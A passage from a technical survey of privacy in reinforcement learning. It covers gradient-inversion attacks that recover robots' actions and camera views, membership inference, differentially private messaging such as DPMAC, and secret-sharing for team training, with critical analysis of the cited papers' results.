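The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. When it is positive, the policy part makes the action more likely. The value part moves the critic's prediction $V$ towards the estimated return $\hat{R}_t$, and the entropy part stops the policy from settling on one action too early. The weights $c_v$ and $c_e$ are fixed. All three parts depend on the observation, but only the policy part contains the action directly.

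The policy's last layer has one column of weights per action. It multiplies each column by a list of features $h$, which earlier layers computed from the observation and which are never negative in the usual design. Leaving out the entropy part, the gradient entries in column $k$ add up to

$$\sigma_k = \hat{A}_t \Big(\sum_i h_i\Big)\big(\pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k = a_t]\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of action $k$, and the last term is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. For example, take an advantage of 1 and features that sum to 4:

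| Action | Probability | Taken? | Column sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | No | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | Yes | 4 × (0.3 − 1) = −2.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | No | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |

The lowest sum marks the action taken. If the advantage were −1, all the signs would flip and the highest sum would mark it. With three or more actions, the server can identify the action without knowing the advantage, because the sum furthest from zero always belongs to the action taken. With two actions, such as moving or staying at the junction, the sums are equal and opposite, so the server needs another source for the advantage's sign, such as the critic's gradient.

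The rule fails if the advantage is zero or the policy is certain of its action, since every column sum is then zero. The entropy part shifts the sums a little. Bhujel and colleagues prove that the rule still gives the right action as long as

$$2\,c_e\, L\, \pi_{\max} < |\hat{A}_t|\,\big(1 - \pi_{a_t} + \min_{k \ne a_t} \pi_k\big)$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the highest probability and $L$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the last layer gives the actions before turning them into probabilities. In the example, with a typical entropy weight of 0.01, the left side is about 0.009 and the right side is 0.9.

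### Rebuilding what the camera saw

No such formula exists for the images, so TRACE trains a decoder, as the attacks on messages do. The attacker gets training pairs of gradients and images by running the victim's network on recordings from other rooms. One part of the decoder compresses each gradient from about 936,000 numbers to 1,024. A second part combines the result with earlier gradients and the images the decoder has already rebuilt, and a third part outputs the new image and the action.

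Earlier steps help because the robot moves only 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, so most of the scene stays in view. A chair leg that one gradient barely registers may be clearer in the gradient before it. The benefit is

$$I(o_t; g_1, \dots, g_{t-1} \mid g_t) = H(o_t \mid g_t) - H(o_t \mid g_1, \dots, g_t) \ge 0$$

This is what the earlier gradients add to the current one. As with longer trip records, it is never negative.

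Bhujel and colleagues trained TRACE on 108 AI2-THOR rooms and tested it on 100 eight-step trajectories from 12 other rooms. They compared it with three image-classification attacks that they had adapted to reinforcement learning. The figures are for agents trained with PPO.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Actions recovered | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG (searches for each image) | 5.5 | 16.6% | 31 s |
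| Inverting Gradients (searches for each image) | 8.7 | 31.5% | 39 s |
| Learning to Invert (trained decoder, one step at a time) | 16.8 | 100% | 1.2 ms |
| TRACE | 18.8 | 100% | 4.5 ms |

A PSNR of 18.8 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 12%. Li and colleagues judged their images recognisable to people at about 21 dB, though their images were larger. TRACE roughly reached that level, at 20.9 dB, after further training on 10% of the recordings from the target rooms, and scored 23.8 dB with half of them.

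The table probably understates how well the two search-based attacks can work. Inverting Gradients also reads the action from the last layer, which by the formula above can work every time, so its score of 31.5% suggests that it was adapted poorly. Li and colleagues got much better images by searching, although from different algorithms.

History also adds only about 2 dB of PSNR for PPO and 1 dB for A2C when the baseline is Learning to Invert with one step. The gain looks larger in tests with a smaller version of TRACE, where PSNR rose from 12.9 dB with one step to 18.7 with eight and 20.3 with 64, but TRACE is a weak attack with one step, where Learning to Invert gets 16.8 dB. Between eight and 64 steps, the average squared error stayed at 0.014 while the spread in PSNR more than doubled, so the longer history seems to sharpen some images and not others. For A2C, little improved after eight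 steps.

Actions leak more reliably than images. From the gradients of the last layers alone, the attack still recovered 99.6% of actions, while image PSNR fell to 14.1 dB. Against a small transformer network, it recovered 99.0% of actions, but image PSNR reached only 14.0 dB. With ten possible actions instead of five, it recovered 99.5% of them. A separate attacker had to be trained for each new type of network. When Bhujel and colleagues cut the attacker's training data to a tenth, about 4,800 sequences, the attack still recovered every action, with image PSNR at 16.3 dB.

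### Pruning, rounding and noise

Bhujel and colleagues tried several ways of altering an agent's gradient before sending it, including DP-SGD, which clips each gradient and adds random noise. Random guessing among the five actions would be right 20% of the time.

| Defence (PPO) | PSNR (dB) | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 99.9% |
| Keep only the largest 10% of entries | 18.8 | 99.9% |
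| Round entries to 4 bits | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 18.1 | 94.9% |
| Add noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 14.2 | 59.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 12.1 | 21.4% |

Discarding nine-tenths of the gradient hardly helps, because the largest entries are enough to rebuild the image. DP-SGD appears to work best, but its results are hard to interpret. Action recovery was 21.4% at both ε = 10 and ε = 5, and 17.6% at ε = 1, and image quality barely changed. The attacker had trained only on clean gradients, so it may have failed because the altered ones were unfamiliar, even if much of the information was still there. A real server would usually know which defence its agents use. It could apply the same clipping and noise to its own training data and train a new attacker, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh attacker against their frozen network. Until someone runs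 this test, the figures for rounding, noise and DP-SGD apply only to an attacker that hasn't adapted to the defence.

Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how well the protected robots could still navigate. A study by He and Anle did measure how well three simulated walking robots performed with plain Gaussian noise added to the gradients. Each cell gives the robot's score, followed by the share of actions the attack recovered.

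| Noise variance | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 / 81% | 108.7 / 84% | 89.6 / 79% |
| 0.001 | 73.5 / 63% | 89.7 / 71% | 68.4 / 69% |
| 0.01 | 35 / 10% | 42.6 / 13% | 41.3 / 14% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 / 2% | 34.5 / 9% | 21.6 / 10% |

At a noise variance of 0.01, the attack mostly fails, but the robots lose 54% to 63% of the score they had with the least noise. At 0.001, they lose 17% to 24%, and the attack still recovers most of the actions. None of the settings gives both good privacy and a good policy.

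### Mixing many steps into one gradient

All of these attacks are easiest when each gradient comes from a single step. When He and Anle tried larger batches in the video game Pong, reconstructions from batches of more than three steps were often only noise. For Hopper, whose observation is a short list of numbers, the error grew about 250-fold between one step and ten but was still small. Cars at the junction also observe a few numbers each, so small batches would probably protect them less than they would protect a robot with a camera.

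In an appendix, Bhujel and colleagues averaged the gradients of four or eight consecutive steps. Averaging over four steps hardly reduced the quality of the reconstructed images. The original attacker, without retraining, reconstructed the last view of each group at 17.9 dB, probably because four consecutive views look much alike. Averaging did hide the order of the actions, so the attacker could only estimate how often the robot took each one. With four steps, a newly trained attacker put about 30% of the actions in the wrong category, compared with 43% for a guess that all five actions were equally common. With eight steps, the attacker's error was 27%, compared with 30% for the same guess, so the gradients revealed little about the actions beyond what anyone could guess. The attacker still reconstructed the last view at 16.0 dB.

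Many federated systems mix their data more thoroughly than this. Agents may shuffle steps from a long recording or update their own network many times before sending anything, and cryptographic methods such as secret sharing can reveal to the server only the sum of many agents' updates. Bhujel and colleagues tested none of these methods but expect them to weaken or remove the sequence that TRACE exploits. TRACE is strong evidence against sending a raw gradient at every step, but much weaker evidence against federated learning as a whole.

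The experiments also concern separate learners that share a task, not a team that acts together. A team could leak more, because if its critic takes the full state as input, the first-layer calculation above applies to all of that input, and one agent's gradient could reveal what all its teammates observed.

### What a finished policy gives away

Early work on privacy attacks in deep reinforcement learning used only the trained policy, not messages or gradients. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, the victim is a robot trained to reach a goal on one 7-by-7 floor plan, using its distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions. The attacker can't see inside the network but can feed it any distance readings and observe the resulting action. The attacker also knows the reward and a few rules about floor plans, such as that walls are one cell thick.

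The attack is a genetic algorithm. It generates random floor plans, trains a new robot on each, and scores each plan by how often its robot acts like the victim. It keeps the best plans, combines pairs of them, flips a few cells at random and repeats. Over 20 floor plans, the attack correctly labelled an average of 95.83% of cells as wall or free space when the victim output a probability for each action, which is about two mistakes per plan. When the victim output only its chosen action, the attack labelled 89.55% correctly, or about five mistakes per plan. Random search had accuracies of 69% and 61% in the same two cases.

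The leak comes from memorisation. One robot kept to its old route even after the researchers had removed every obstacle. The paper suggests that policies that work in unfamiliar places would leak less, but does not test this. If it is right, robots that train in many rooms, as is now common, are less exposed than the 2019 figures imply.

A second attack in the paper identifies the setting a policy was trained in from a list of candidates. The attacker trains its own policies in each candidate setting, records how well each policy does in all the settings, and trains a classifier on the results. The attack identified with 94.3% accuracy which of five levels of road friction a simulated racing car had trained on, and with 81.3% accuracy which of six body designs a hopping robot had. Li and colleagues then studied this leak in the gradients that agents send while learning, rather than in the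 finished policy, and TRACE extended the work to sequences of gradients.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tests such attacks on three simulated robots that learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The attacker first trains a similar policy on its own recordings, so it knows which ones that policy learned from. It then pairs each recording with a run of the policy from the same starting point, keeps only the actions, and trains a classifier to identify the pairs in which the policy learned from the recording.

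The classifier was right more than 84% of the time for single trajectories and more than 97% for groups of trajectories. Longer trajectories made it more accurate. When Gomrokchi and colleagues shuffled the steps in the attacker's training recordings, the classifier's accuracy dropped considerably, so it relies heavily on the order of the actions. The learning algorithm, BCQ, is designed to favour actions like those in its training data, which probably makes its policies easier to attack than most.

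Differential privacy limits this attack. If each record is a whole trajectory and δ = 0, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach 84% accuracy only if ε is at least 1.66. Data owners can also use the same kind of signal to check which data set a policy learned from. Bhujel and colleagues describe a later method, ORL-Auditor (2023), which does this by using cumulative rewards as a fingerprint.

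### What an onlooker can infer from actions

Others may still be able to see the actions of an agent that shares nothing. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, simulated a small aircraft that circles a target and an observer that sees only its steering commands. The method was meant to help vehicles coordinate without radio contact, but a curious observer could use it too. The observer knows the aircraft's policy, how the aircraft flies, and roughly where it started, with a typical error of 50 metres in each direction. At every step, the observer predicts the next command from its estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity, then corrects the estimate by comparing the prediction with the real command.

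After 200 seconds, the observer's estimate of the position of an aircraft flown by an ordinary policy was within 10 metres in about 60% of 14,500 flights. The observer lost track of the aircraft completely in 31.8% of flights, and the median error in the rest was 3.85 metres. Most of the information comes from the approach, because an aircraft in a steady circle steers the same way at every point and the observer learns little about its position.

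Enriquez Fernandez and Bird then trained a second policy with an extra reward for being easy to track. Its median error was 1.29 metres with no flights excluded, and it stayed near the target almost as well as the first policy. Its path was still roughly a circle, with the centre slightly to one side of the target. This small change made the aircraft much easier to locate, so a penalty for being easy to track might make it much harder to locate while keeping it almost as close to the target, but they did not try this.

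## How far does random noise protect messages, and what does it cost the team?

Random noise can give messages a privacy guarantee that holds against every decoder, which adversarial training cannot do. But if the guarantee is strict enough to hide a single observation, the message carries very little information. The noise does the least harm to teams that hardly need messages.

### Randomised response

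Survey researchers devised randomised response in the 1960s to ask people about embarrassing subjects. In *DPMAC*, Zhao, Ze and colleagues apply it to a game in which each of $N$ agents holds a private bit, 0 or 1, and tries to guess the sum of everyone's bits. Before an agent sends its bit, it replaces the bit with a fair coin flip with probability

$$p = \frac{2}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

This makes the message differentially private with budget ε and δ = 0. At ε = 1, $p$ is 0.538. Half of the coin flips match the true bit, so the agent sends the wrong bit with probability 0.269.

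Suppose there are five agents, and the other four agents' bits sum to 3. The four bits that the fifth agent receives sum to 2.46 on average, because the noise pulls the total towards 2. Everyone knows $p$, so the receiver can correct for this. If $x_j$ is the bit it receives from agent $j$, its estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{1-p}\Big(\sum_{j \ne i} x_j - \frac{(N-1)\,p}{2}\Big)$$

On average this gives (2.46 − 1.08) / 0.462 = 3, the right answer.

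The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error. The received sum has a standard deviation of 0.89, and dividing by 0.462 raises it to about 1.9, even though the true sum can only lie between 0 and 4. If the bits are fair coin flips, an agent that ignores its messages and always guesses 2 has a typical error of only 1. An agent that makes the best use of the messages, by treating each one as 73% reliable, has a typical error of 0.89. At ε = 1, the messages therefore remove 11% of the error, whereas messages without noise would remove all of it. This loss is hard to see in the *DPMAC* game because the reward depends on an agent's average guess rather than on each guess.

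Surveys can use this much noise because they have many respondents. The typical error in the estimated share of ones is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 respondents and 48 points with four, which is closer to the size of most teams of agents.

### Learned messages with added noise

Zhao and colleagues then build a method for deep reinforcement learning, also called DPMAC. At each step, an agent does the following:

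1. It receives its observation $o$ and the noisy messages that its teammates sent at the previous step.
2. A receiver network merges the messages, and the policy picks an action $a$ from the observation and the merged message.
3. A sender network reads $o$ and $a$ and outputs the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). The agent draws a message $z$ of eight numbers from it.
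4. The agent adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each number, and sends the result.

A teammate therefore receives

$$m \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\; \Sigma + \sigma^2 I)$$

Each agent adds noise to its message before sending it, so no agent has to trust a server or a teammate. The receiver network is part of the policy, so the gradient that trains the policy also flows back through the noisy messages into the teammates' sender networks. Senders and receivers therefore both learn with the noise present.

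Theorem 5.1 in the paper sets the amount of noise:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{14\,\gamma_2\,\gamma_1^2\,N C^2 \alpha}{\beta\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon(1-\beta)} + 1$$

- $C$ is the greatest length a message may have before the noise. The sender shrinks anything longer, since an extreme message could stand out from any fixed amount of noise.
- $N$ is the number of agents, and $\gamma_2$ is the share of them that receive the message.
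- $\gamma_1$ is the share of the agent's past steps that the sender samples to compute the message. A step that rarely enters a message needs less noise to hide it.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the proof, which uses Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that is easier to add up over many messages. $\beta$ is the part of the budget spent on the messages, and the rest pays for converting the result back to ordinary differential privacy.

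Since $\alpha$ also grows as ε shrinks, cutting the budget to a tenth makes the noise about ten times larger.

The theorem has a further condition, that $\sigma^2$ is at least $2.8\,C^2$. The noise in each of the eight numbers then has a standard deviation of at least $1.67\,C$, although the whole message is at most $C$ long. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, such a message can carry at most

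$$\frac{8}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{1}{8 \times 2.8}\Big) \approx 0.25 \text{ bits}$$

A car would need at least four of these messages to tell another car reliably whether it is turning left or right.

The real limit may be much lower. In the paper's pseudocode, the sender reads only the current observation and action, sends the message to every teammate, and never clips it. Clipping is essential to the guarantee. And if the current observation always enters the message, the discount for sampling doesn't apply to it. Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, give the standard amount of noise for hiding a change of size $\Delta$:

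$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{2\varepsilon}\Big(q + \sqrt{q^2 + 2\varepsilon}\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. Two messages of length $C$ can differ by up to $2C$, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 the noise added to each number must have a standard deviation of about $7.7\,C$. With that much noise, a message carries at most about a hundredth of a bit. Zhao and colleagues don't state the values of $C$, $\beta$ or the sampling rates in their experiments, so readers can't work out how much noise their agents faced.

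### Can a private message be as good as an ordinary one?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the sender can learn to compensate for privacy noise by lowering the variance of its own messages. Suppose the best message has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1. The sender can learn a variance of 3, and the receiver then gets exactly the best distribution. But if the best message has a variance of 0.25, the noise alone has four times that variance, and the sender cannot reduce it.

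So the argument works only if the best message for a given observation and action already has variance of at least $\sigma^2$ in every direction. This is unlikely for most useful messages. A car that reports its position, for example, should send nearly the same message every time it is in the same place.

Clipping rules out the favourable case for messages within the limit. A message of length at most $C$ can't have a total variance above $C^2$, but the noise has a variance of at least $2.8\,C^2$ in each number. Even in the favourable case, the private message does only as well as a well-trained ordinary one, because a sender without noise could learn the same best distribution.

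### How the teams performed

Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC on three tasks in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In cooperative navigation, three agents each head for a landmark and avoid collisions. In cooperative communication and navigation, each agent knows only where its teammate's target is, so it depends on the teammate to find its own. In predator-prey, three predators chase two faster prey for 40 steps.

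The DPMAC paper compares DPMAC with two other communication methods, TarMAC and I2C, and with MADDPG, the method DPMAC is built on, whose agents send no messages. It runs each method with five random seeds, using privacy budgets (ε) of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and a δ of 0.0001. TarMAC and I2C get noise of the same variance as DPMAC.

At ε = 0.1, TarMAC and I2C both did worse than MADDPG, whose agents don't exchange messages. At ε = 1, I2C still failed on all three tasks, and TarMAC fell below MADDPG on predator-prey. DPMAC tolerated the noise better. The table compares it with MADDPG. The last two rows use more noise, enough to protect all the messages in an episode rather than only those in one step.

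| Budget | Navigation | Communication and navigation | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 per step | Better | About equal | Better |
| ε = 0.1 per step | Better | About equal | Better |
| ε = 1 per episode | Better | About equal | Better |
| ε = 0.1 per episode | Better | About equal | Worse |

The middle column is the most informative because its task most clearly requires agents to communicate. DPMAC beat the team that didn't communicate by a wide margin without noise, but only matched it once noise was added, at every privacy budget in the table.

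On the other two tasks, it isn't clear that the messages caused DPMAC's lead. DPMAC also has networks that MADDPG lacks, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a control in which the messages are pure noise. On predator-prey, DPMAC with ε = 0.1 or 1 per step beat DPMAC without noise. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the sender's ability to adjust to the noise, but adjusting can at best recover the performance lost to noise. Noise may have helped training in some other way, for example by stopping the agents from relying on poor messages, or the gap may be chance, since there were only five runs.

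At ε = 0.01 per step, DPMAC got clearly worse on predator-prey but still did well on the other two tasks. At that ε, a bit sent by randomised response is wrong 49.75% of the time. If the guarantee covers the current observation, the messages can have contributed almost nothing to those results.

Zhao and colleagues measured only the team's reward and didn't run an inference attack, so the only evidence that DPMAC protects privacy is the proof, and the pseudocode doesn't match the proof. An attack would be an easy check. At ε = 0.1, no decoder should correctly identify which of two equally likely observations produced a message more than about 52.5% of the time, and a decoder that did better would show that the noise was too weak.

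### How privacy runs out over time

An observer who receives many noisy messages about the same fact can average out the noise. If an agent sends the same bit 25 times by randomised response at ε = 1, with new coin flips each time, a majority vote over the copies is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The simplest way to track the total privacy loss is to add up the budgets of the messages. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026), in which agents teach one another in pairs, adds up both ε and δ, so a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one update becomes (Kε, Kδ) after $K$ updates.

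Theorem 5.1 covers a single step. A corollary in the appendix to *DPMAC* extends it to an episode of $T$ steps by multiplying the noise variance by $T$. For the 40 steps of predator-prey, this makes the standard deviation of the noise 6.3 times larger. If the noise stays the same, the privacy budget grows instead. With $\beta$ = 0.5, for example, the paper's formula turns ε = 1 per step into 20.5 per episode, though choosing $\alpha$ again for the whole episode tightens this bound to about 7.2. Even at 7.2, an observer who starts at even odds could become 99.9% certain.

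The corollary still leaves two gaps. It covers only one episode, but a commuter makes hundreds of trips a year. Protecting 500 trips as one record would require another 500-fold increase in variance. The reduction for sampling also assumes that the two records being compared differ in a single step, whereas two different routes differ in nearly every step.

A team that sends fewer messages can add less noise to each one and keep the same privacy budget for the episode. Zuo and colleagues' agents needed only a twentieth of their messages on the hard junction, which would make the required noise about 4.5 times smaller. But adding noise to the messages doesn't hide when they are sent, which can also reveal information.

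Some systems can communicate forever while their total privacy loss stays finite. Maithripala, Qiu and Lin (2026) prove this in *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates* for agents that jointly solve an optimisation problem, with noise that shrinks geometrically over time. The guarantee covers the complete record of their messages. Such a result is possible when the effect of the private data on each new message shrinks faster than the noise, so that each message leaks less than the last. For example, if the privacy loss is 0.1 at the first message and falls by a tenth each time, the losses add up to 1. But these agents are protecting a fixed objective while they settle on a solution. The effect of a moving car's private data doesn't fade, because the car has a new position to hide at every step.

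Other work relies on the noise that a radio channel already adds. Ma, Spurgeon and colleagues (2026), in *Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy in Distributed Cooperative Control?*, prove that this noise alone can keep the privacy loss bounded, and that the agents' tracking error stays bounded too. In their model, the noise depends on how far apart neighbouring agents' states are. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (2026) uses a more physical model that includes transmitter and receiver faults, signal loss over distance, and obstacles. Under suitable design conditions, the total privacy loss stays bounded over unlimited time.

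This protects only how an agent weighs accurate tracking against effort, not where the agent is. The argument also holds only if the receiver gets the raw noisy values. Digital radios use error-correcting codes to remove most channel noise, which would also remove the privacy.

### Policies that depend less on teammates

If noise makes messages unreliable, a team can learn to rely on them less. Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) tested this with two simulated robots on a grid in *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*. To reach their targets, the robots must pass each other through one of two narrow corridors without colliding.

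The robots tell each other their positions, but with errors. At each step, a robot looks at the position it last reported and lists the $\rho$ cells it could have reached from there in one move. If its true position is on the list, it reports the truth with probability

$$\tau = \frac{1}{(\rho - 1)\,e^{-\varepsilon/k} + 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other cells at random. If its true position isn't on the list, it picks any listed cell at random. The reported path is therefore always one that a robot could have driven.

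The number $k$ is how many positions in a path the guarantee covers. Once the earlier reports are fixed, each true position affects only one new report, so if two paths differ in $k$ positions, only $k$ reports help tell which path is real. Each contributes at most ε/k, so the total is at most ε no matter how long the path is. Chen and colleagues used ε = 1 and $k$ = 3. For two routes that differ in 30 positions, the bound rises to 10, which guarantees almost no privacy.

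Even so, the noise is severe. In an open part of the grid, with five reachable cells, τ is 0.26, compared with 0.20 for a robot that reports cells at random. After a few false reports, the true position usually can't be reached from the reported path, and the reports become a random walk.

To find policies that survive this, Chen and colleagues measure how closely the agents' behaviour is linked. The total correlation of a set of policies is

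$$C_\pi = \sum_{i} H(\text{path of agent } i) - H(\text{paths of all agents together})$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, as before. Suppose each robot uses the left corridor half the time, and the two always choose opposite corridors. Each choice has one bit of entropy, but so does the pair, so the total correlation is 1 bit, and the robots have to communicate to achieve it. If instead the first robot always goes left and the second always goes right, the total correlation is zero. They still never collide, and they have no need of messages.

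The planner looks for policies that maximise

$$v - 0.01\,\ell - 0.4\,C_\pi$$

where $v$ is the probability of success with truthful messages and $\ell$ is the expected number of steps. Over 1,000 simulated runs, policies chosen only for success fell from a 99% success rate with truthful messages to 13% with noisy ones. The minimum-dependency policies still succeeded 92% of the time with noisy messages, about 3 percentage points less than with truthful ones, and their success rate stayed high at every privacy level tested.

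In a second test, four servers had to finish their repairs without too many being out of service at once. The minimum-dependency policies succeeded more than 87% of the time even at the strongest privacy level. The ordinary policies took 30 to 40 steps with truthful messages, because each server waited for the others to be in particular states before it acted. The minimum-dependency policies took 3 to 6 steps but had a small risk of failure.

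Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on success with noisy messages. With the minus sign in the exponent that their proof requires (the printed theorem omits it), the limit is

$$v_{\text{noisy}} \ge v - \sqrt{1 - e^{-C_\pi}\big((\rho-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon/k} + 1\big)^{-N\ell}}$$

The formula shows why a lower total correlation should help, but it is far too loose to predict results. For two robots that take ten steps each with five reachable cells, the last factor is about $10^{-12}$, so under the formula the success rate may fall by up to 100 percentage points. The evidence for the method comes from the experiments, which use small, fully known environments and a central planner instead of deep networks.

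Chen and colleagues acknowledge that not every task has a solution of this kind. At a junction, the equivalent of the two corridors would be fixed time slots for each road. Cars could then cross without revealing their positions, but they would sometimes wait at an empty junction.

### Who adds the noise, and who is listening

Most of the newer theory on private sharing covers control problems and games with known mathematics, not deep reinforcement learning. Chiu and Hale show that noise doesn't always make agents worse off. In their games, each agent's cost depends on its distance from a target and its steering effort, and it sends a noisy version of its target to a central computer. They prove that this noise can't reduce anyone's cost when every agent wants to be near the targets. In their example, noise with ε = 1 raises one agent's average cost from 6.03 to 8.04. In a second game, which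 rewards the agent for keeping away from its target, noise lowers its average cost from −4.47 to −6.45.

We can learn little from these figures about how noise changes the agents' behaviour, because Chiu and Hale measure the distance to the noisy target instead of the true one. The noise has a variance of 1 in each of two directions, which adds 2 to the cost in the first game and subtracts 2 from the cost in the second, whatever the agents do. This accounts for almost the whole difference in both games.

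Performance also depends on who adds the noise. In *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Qiao and Wang, 2024), an algorithm learns a two-player zero-sum game from the records of many pairs of users, and the privacy guarantee covers each pair's whole trajectory. Qiao and Wang bound the regret, the total amount by which play falls short of the best possible. If users trust a central system to add the noise, privacy adds a term to the bound that hardly grows with the number of steps $T$. If users add noise to their own records before sending them, the extra term grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many steps would double it. DPMAC's agents also add their own noise, but Qiao and Wang point out that work on private messages, including DPMAC, has no regret guarantee.

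The accuracy lost to noise also depends on how much the observer can read. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies large networks of players who each interact only with their neighbours and want to keep their payoffs private. The players send each other noisy versions of their strategies until nobody can gain much by changing strategy. If an observer reads every channel, the players cannot have both high accuracy and strong privacy. With payoffs between −1 and 1, getting the average possible gain below 1/112 requires a Rényi privacy budget of at least 0.55, however many players there are.

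If the observer reads only a limited number of channels, both the possible gain and the privacy budget can shrink towards zero as the network grows. A change in one player's payoffs takes many rounds to reach distant players in a sparse network, and it hardly shows in a dense one because each player averages over many neighbours. This helps against an eavesdropper near one car, but not when every agent broadcasts to the whole team, because any curious teammate can then read every channel.

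## Can agents train together without revealing their data to one another?

Agents can train as a team without pooling their records if the training method combines their data only through a sum. Each agent then needs only one number about its teammates for each training example, and the agents can compute that number without revealing their inputs to one another. The trained networks can still leak training data, and adding noise to limit this leak reduced a small test team's wins by about a fifth.

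### Splitting the team's value into a sum

When a team shares one reward, it's hard to tell which agent earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two resulting problems. If a single network controls all the agents, one may learn something useful while another learns to do nothing, because the second agent's experiments lower the team's reward. If the agents learn separately, each gets credit and blame for things its teammates did that it couldn't see.

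Their solution, value decomposition, gives each agent its own network and assumes that the team's action value is the sum of the networks' outputs:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The total is highest when each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, so the agents can act separately after training. During training, a central node normally runs everyone's pooled records through all the networks. For each record, it compares the team's prediction with what happened next:

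$$\Delta = r + \sum_i v_i, \qquad v_i = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i^-(h_i', a') - Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward, $h_i'$ is agent $i$'s next history, and $Q_i^-$ is an older copy of its network, which keeps training stable. The team error Δ is positive if things went better than the networks predicted. Training minimises $\Delta^2$, and its gradient for the weights $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s network is

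$$\frac{\partial \Delta^2}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\Delta\, \frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The last factor depends only on agent $i$'s own network and records. Everything the agent needs to know about its teammates is in the single number Δ.

Gohari and colleagues built their algorithm, PE-VDN, on this observation. Each agent keeps its records and trains its own network. For every record in a training batch, each agent computes $v_i$ and shares it with the others, and they all sum the values to get Δ. The gradients are the same as in central training, so the team should learn equally well.

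### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Each $v_i$ still depends on the agent's private history, so PE-VDN hides it with additive secret sharing. An agent splits its number into random pieces that add up to the number modulo a prime $p$, which means that only the remainder after division by $p$ counts. Suppose three cars hold the values 7, 12 and −4, and $p$ is 101:

| | Piece for car A | Piece for car B | Piece for car C |
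|---|---|---|---|
| Car A splits 7 | 20 | 55 | 33 |
| Car B splits 12 | 60 | 10 | 43 |
| Car C splits −4 | 5 | 70 | 22 |
| Column sum, modulo 101 | 85 | 34 | 98 |

Car A's pieces add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Car C's add up to 97, which represents −4 because it is 4 less than 101. Each car keeps one of its pieces and sends the other two to its teammates, then adds up its column and broadcasts the result. The column sums add up to 217, or 15 modulo 101, which matches 7 + 12 − 4. If the team's reward was −10, the team error is 5.

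Two of a car's three pieces reveal nothing about its value, since the missing piece could be any number from 0 to 100 and each would give a different value. The method works only for whole numbers, so PE-VDN multiplies each value by a power of ten and drops any remaining decimal digits. With $p$ = 101, totals must also be between −50 and 50, but a larger prime allows larger totals.

The total itself can still reveal an agent's value. If cars B and C share their values with each other, they can subtract 12 and −4 from 15 and learn that car A's value is 7. In a team of two, each agent can do this alone, so secret sharing gives no protection from the other agent. In a larger team, all the agents but one would have to collude to learn the remaining agent's value exactly. Any method that gives everyone the exact total has this limit. The agents also get a new total each time training returns to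 a record, and Gohari and colleagues don't test how much a long series of totals reveals about a teammate's history.

The cars must also encrypt the pieces they send. Suppose an eavesdropper reads the 60 and the 5 on their way to car A and then hears car A broadcast 85. Car A must have kept 20, which together with the 55 and 33 it sent out gives 7.

Gohari and colleagues don't report traffic or running times, but the traffic can be calculated from the algorithm. If each broadcast counts as one transmission per receiver, $N$ agents send $2N(N-1)$ numbers for every time step in a batch, which is 12 for three agents and 180 for ten. With three agents, a batch of 32 episodes with 50 steps each would require 19,200 numbers. PE-VDN repeats the exchange whenever an episode appears in a batch, whereas a central node needs each record only once. Every agent also has to wait for all the others, and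 the protocol assumes that they send their pieces honestly.

### Adding noise while the data keep changing

To limit what the finished networks leak, PE-VDN trains them with DP-SGD, which replaces the usual update with four steps:

1. The team draws a batch in which every stored episode has the same probability $q$ of appearing.
2. Each agent computes a gradient for every episode in the batch, and scales any gradient longer than a limit $C$ down to length $C$.
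3. It adds up the gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every entry, where $z$ is a chosen multiplier.
4. It updates its network with the result.

No episode can change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides changes of that size. A separate calculation, the moments accountant, tracks the privacy budget over many updates. According to *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the budget grows roughly in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates.

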